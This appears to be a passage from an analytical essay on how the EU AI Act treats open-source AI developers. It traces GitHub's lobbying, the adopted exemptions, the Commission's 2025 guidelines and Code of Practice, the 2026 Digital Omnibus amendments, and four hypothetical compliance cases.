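*A Frankenstein-like approach* (2023), by GitHub's coalition partner Open Future, called the deal's tiers "very similar" to the coalition's joint paper. But it criticised the additional exemption as too lenient on open source, because it excused many open models from documentation that the coalition had wanted from everyone. Open models could now be less well documented than closed ones, and companies that wanted to avoid paperwork had a reason to misuse open licences. Creative Commons, another member, was more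 pleased with the extra "breathing room", though it called the computing threshold arbitrary.

GitHub's October 2022 paper cannot have inspired Parliament's exemption, since the legal affairs committee had published its version five weeks earlier. GitHub had been active in the debate since 2021 and may have spoken to members before the committee published, but no public record shows what it said to them. GitHub also took some of its suggested wording from text that Voss had considered, including the sentence that freed developers from helping downstream companies.

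The best evidence for GitHub's influence is in Parliament's Recital 12b. GitHub had quoted a passage about commercial activity from the Commission's proposed Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, and asked for similar clarity in the AI Act. The recital repeats parts of that passage almost word for word and also protects posting on open repositories, which was close to GitHub's main commercial interest. Still, Parliament was working on both laws and could have copied the passage without GitHub's help.

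GitHub's most specific requests failed. The Council kept Article 4a(2) and the words "including as open source software", and Parliament kept the sentence that GitHub and its allies had asked it to strike. The two-tier idea fared better, but Open Future had published a version of it in May 2023, two months before the joint paper. Others were also lobbying for open models, including Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, which sent its own amendments, *Grassroots innovation in open models*. Three large governments were pressing for lighter rules too, so GitHub probably had more effect on the wording of Parliament's exemption than on the final deal over models. McKinley's commentary came a month after Parliament's vote, so it could only have influenced that final deal.

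## What the adopted Act gives open-source developers

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) has separate open-source rules for AI systems, components and general-purpose models. A developer can be exempt under one rule and still have duties under another.

### Systems and components

Under Article 2(12), the Act "does not apply to AI systems released under free and open-source licences". The exemption does not cover systems that are banned, that carry disclosure duties, or that somebody places on the market or puts into service as high-risk systems. It therefore applies mostly to systems that would have very few obligations under the Act anyway. Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide, calls the exception "surprisingly limited" and says the Act often does apply to open-source projects.

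Article 25(4) is more useful to developers who make components. It requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with each supplier, setting out what information, technical access and other help the supplier will give. Developers who publish tools or components under an open licence don't need this agreement, unless the component is a general-purpose model. Recital 89 encourages but doesn't require them to publish model cards and datasheets, which is almost exactly what McKinley had proposed.

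Developers lose this relief if they make money from the component. Under Recital 103, this includes charging a price, selling technical support or other related services, and using people's personal data for most purposes other than improving the software's security or compatibility. Sales between microenterprises, the EU's smallest class of business, are an exception.

Under the same recital, posting components in an open repository "should not, in itself, constitute a monetisation". This is weaker than Parliament's 2023 draft, under which posting did not count as placing on the market. The final wording protects a developer's claim to the exemption but leaves open whether free publication can be a commercial activity. Recital 97 lists direct download as one way to place a general-purpose model on the market.

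### General-purpose models

Article 53(2) exempts providers of open general-purpose models from two of the four basic duties: writing technical documentation for the authorities and giving information to companies that build on the model. Article 54(6) also exempts providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. To qualify, the licence must let anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model, and the provider must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use it. Under Recital 102, the licence may still require users to credit the original provider and to apply similar terms if they distribute the model.

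Providers of open models still have the other two duties, which are to have a copyright policy and to publish a summary of the training material. According to Recital 104, this is because publishing a model under an open licence does not necessarily reveal much about its training data. The summary requirement deals with part of the open-washing problem, because a company can no longer release weights without disclosing anything about the data. But under Recital 107 the summary should be broad rather than technically detailed, mainly so that copyright holders can enforce their rights. A provider could comply by listing the main datasets and describing the rest in prose, which would be little help to a company trying to find out why its hiring tool marks down women.

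The relief does not apply to models with systemic risk. A provider must notify the Commission's AI Office within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it, and can argue that the model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, based on factors such as its number of users and its autonomy. Recital 112 says early notice is especially important for open models, because safety measures may be harder to apply after release.

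### How GitHub's requests fared

The table compares the main requests that GitHub made in 2022 and 2023, alone or with partners, with the adopted text.

| Request | Outcome | The adopted Act |
|---|---|---|
| Models and code should not count as AI systems | Partly granted | Recital 97 agrees about models, but general-purpose models have duties of their own |
| Code hosts should not count as distributors | Refused | Article 3(7) makes no exception for them |
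| The research exemption should cover sharing open-source work | Refused | Under Article 2(8), it ends once a system or model is on the market |
| Drop the duties on pre-trained models | Partly granted | The Council's clause is gone, but Article 53 covers general-purpose models |
| Exempt open-source systems until high-risk use or sale | Granted | Article 2(12), which also excludes banned systems and those with disclosure duties |
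| No duty to help downstream companies | Partly granted | Article 25(4) frees open components, except general-purpose models |
| Define "AI component" | Partly granted | Recital 103 describes the term, but Article 3 does not define it |
| Posting in a public repository should not bring developers under the Act | Partly granted | Recital 103 says only that posting is not monetisation |
| Allow limited real-world testing | Partly granted | Allowed under formal conditions, but outside the research exemption |
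| Two tiers of duties for models | Granted | The upper tier depends on systemic risk, even for non-commercial models |

GitHub got more of what it wanted on small components than on anything involving large models. It also did not get the exception that would have protected its own business. However, Article 2(5) preserves the EU's existing limits on the liability of online intermediaries, so GitHub has some protection under the Digital Services Act.

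### McKinley's verdict and the guidance that followed

In September 2024, Tech Brew asked McKinley whether the Act had done enough for open source. "I think that still remains to be seen," she said. She was glad that the Act addressed open source, but the codes of practice and other details were still unwritten, and GitHub wanted to make sure that developers would be able to follow them. In the same interview, she said of California's AI bills that requirements don't need to be easy, but they do need to be clear.

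The Act wasn't clear by that standard. It did not specify how large a model had to be to count as general-purpose, beyond mentioning models with at least a billion parameters in Recital 98, and it left the limits of an open licence vague. It did not, however, require fully public datasets, a requirement McKinley had said could have pitfalls.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, supplied many of the missing details. As a rough test, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

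The guidelines do not count a licence as open if it allows only research or non-commercial use, forbids redistribution, sets limits based on the number of users, or requires a separate licence for some commercial uses. Meta's Llama licences seem not to qualify because they require companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. An open licence may, however, include proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger safety or fundamental rights.

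The guidelines are more lenient for open-source companies than Recital 103, which mentions technical support without distinguishing required from optional support. Under the guidelines, a provider monetises a model if it offers the model free to academics but charges businesses, or if users must buy support to get the model. Selling optional services alongside a model that anyone can use for free does not count as monetisation.

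The guidelines don't bind the courts. But they explain how the Commission reads the Act and will guide its enforcement, as Slaughter and May's *What do the open source exemptions for GPAI models mean for you?* points out.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission, also came out in July 2025. Providers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. Its transparency chapter does not apply to open models without systemic risk, which matches Article 53(2). The copyright chapter applies to open models too. Most providers must forbid copyright infringement in their terms of use, but a provider of an open model can instead warn users against it in the documentation, because a ban could make the licence less open. The safety chapter covers all models with systemic risk. It requires developers to protect the weights from theft,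 but only until they publish them.

So the codes and guidance gave developers more or less the clarity McKinley wanted, at least for models, but they could not add exemptions that the Act lacks.

### The comparison with California

GitHub cited a different European code in its 2026 dispute over California's AI Transparency Act. A proposed amendment, SB 1000, would have required developers to revoke the licences of downstream users who failed to meet certain obligations. When GitHub announced the coalition's letter that June, it recommended the approach of the EU's code on marking and labelling AI-generated content. GitHub said that code only requires open-source developers to use their documentation to tell downstream users about good practice.

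The comparison helps only on licences, and it makes European law look more lenient than it is. Article 2(12) gives no exemption to open-source systems with disclosure duties, so the leniency comes only from a voluntary code. The coalition's critics within the free-software world included the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects. It called the California law good on balance and suggested that the companies disliked it because it would create work for them.

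### The Digital Omnibus and enforcement

In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments to simplify the AI Act. The European Parliament and Council adopted the resulting *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) the following July. It did not change Articles 2(12), 53 and 54, so the main open-source exemptions are the same as in 2024. Three of the changes it did make matter to open-source developers.

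- **Later dates for high-risk systems.** The duties for systems in listed areas such as hiring now start on 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, they start in August 2028.
- **Fines for missing supplier agreements.** Breaches of Article 25(4) can now lead to fines. The new wording also names AI models among the things a supplier might provide, but the sentence with the open-source exemption still lists only tools, services, processes and components. A strict reader could conclude that small open models have lost their relief. That is probably wrong, because Recital 103 counts models as components.
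- **New bans.** Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers systems built for this purpose, and also those that can easily do it and lack reasonable safeguards.

The new bans are the most serious for open image generators because Article 2(12) does not protect banned systems. Providers must account for foreseeable ways to bypass their safeguards without significant technical changes. A filter that users can remove by deleting one line of code, as they could with Stable Diffusion, would probably not be enough. Recital 12 makes some allowance for open-source releases in correcting misuse afterwards.

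On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models by evaluating the models, restricting access to them and fining providers, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

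National authorities are further behind. In her 2024 interview, McKinley wondered who the regulators would be. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 member states had told the Commission which body would be their contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline had passed the previous August.

### Four cases

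Suppose a few volunteer programmers maintain a free library that prepares text for language models. The library is neither an AI system nor a model, so they have no duties as providers. If the Munich company builds the library into its hiring tool, Article 25(4) exempts them from needing a written agreement with the company. They could lose this exemption if they sell technical support, but customers who pay for support normally have a contract with them already.

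**A non-profit's open model below the threshold.** Suppose the volunteers behind the hiring tool's language model have formed a non-profit and trained a new version on donated computers. It has 7 billion parameters and learned from 3 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) ≈ 1.3 × 10^23 operations

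That is just enough to make it a general-purpose model, but about 80 times too small for the presumption of systemic risk. If the non-profit uses an open licence and earns nothing from the model, it needs only the copyright policy and the data summary. It may not need even those, because the Act does not cover development outside commercial activity, according to a Hugging Face guide, *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules*. However, the Commission's guidelines list uploading a model to a public repository as an example of placing it on the market.

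Article 25(4) is a bigger problem for the non-profit. Its open-source exemption doesn't cover general-purpose models, so the Act seems to require a written agreement between the non-profit and the Munich company, even though the two may never have been in touch. The non-profit would then have to provide much of the help that Article 53(2) excuses it from providing. It could argue that publishing a model for everyone differs from supplying it to a particular company. The Commission must issue guidelines on Article 25, which could settle the point.

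A university group that publishes its model on GitHub could fall under the Act despite its exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, but an open licence also allows other uses. Article 2(8) covers research only until the model is on the market. A research-only licence would strengthen the group's claim to the research exemption, but under the Commission's guidelines the model would then no longer count as open source. Recital 109 says that people who develop models for scientific research should not have to comply with the general-purpose duties, but a recital can't create an exemption by itself.

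If a company releases the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same rule of thumb gives 3.6 × 10^25 training operations, which is above the threshold. Despite the open licence, the company has all the basic duties and the extra ones for systemic risk. It has to do the most important work before release, since nobody can recall downloaded copies.

The Munich company selling the hiring tool gets nothing from the open-source rules, even if it publishes the whole tool under an open licence, because the tool is high-risk. It can fine-tune the non-profit's model without taking on the duties of a model provider, as long as it stays under the computing limit in the Commission's guidelines. That limit is a third of the computation used to train the original model, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose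 AI models*. Here that is about 4 × 10^22 operations, far more than fine-tuning normally takes.

高 reports that downstream firms can now complain to the AI Office if the supplier of a closed model fails to give them technical information. Article 53 does not require the non-profit to provide this information, which gives the company another reason to prefer a closed model.

The company can also keep selling the same tool to private employers without meeting the high-risk requirements if it sells its first copy before 2 December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design afterwards. The non-profit, if it is covered at all, must have its copyright policy and data summary ready when it releases the model, and the Commission can already fine it for failing to do so. The Act's duties therefore apply to the maker of the model at least 16 months before they apply to the company that sells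 the product, which is the opposite of what McKinley asked for.
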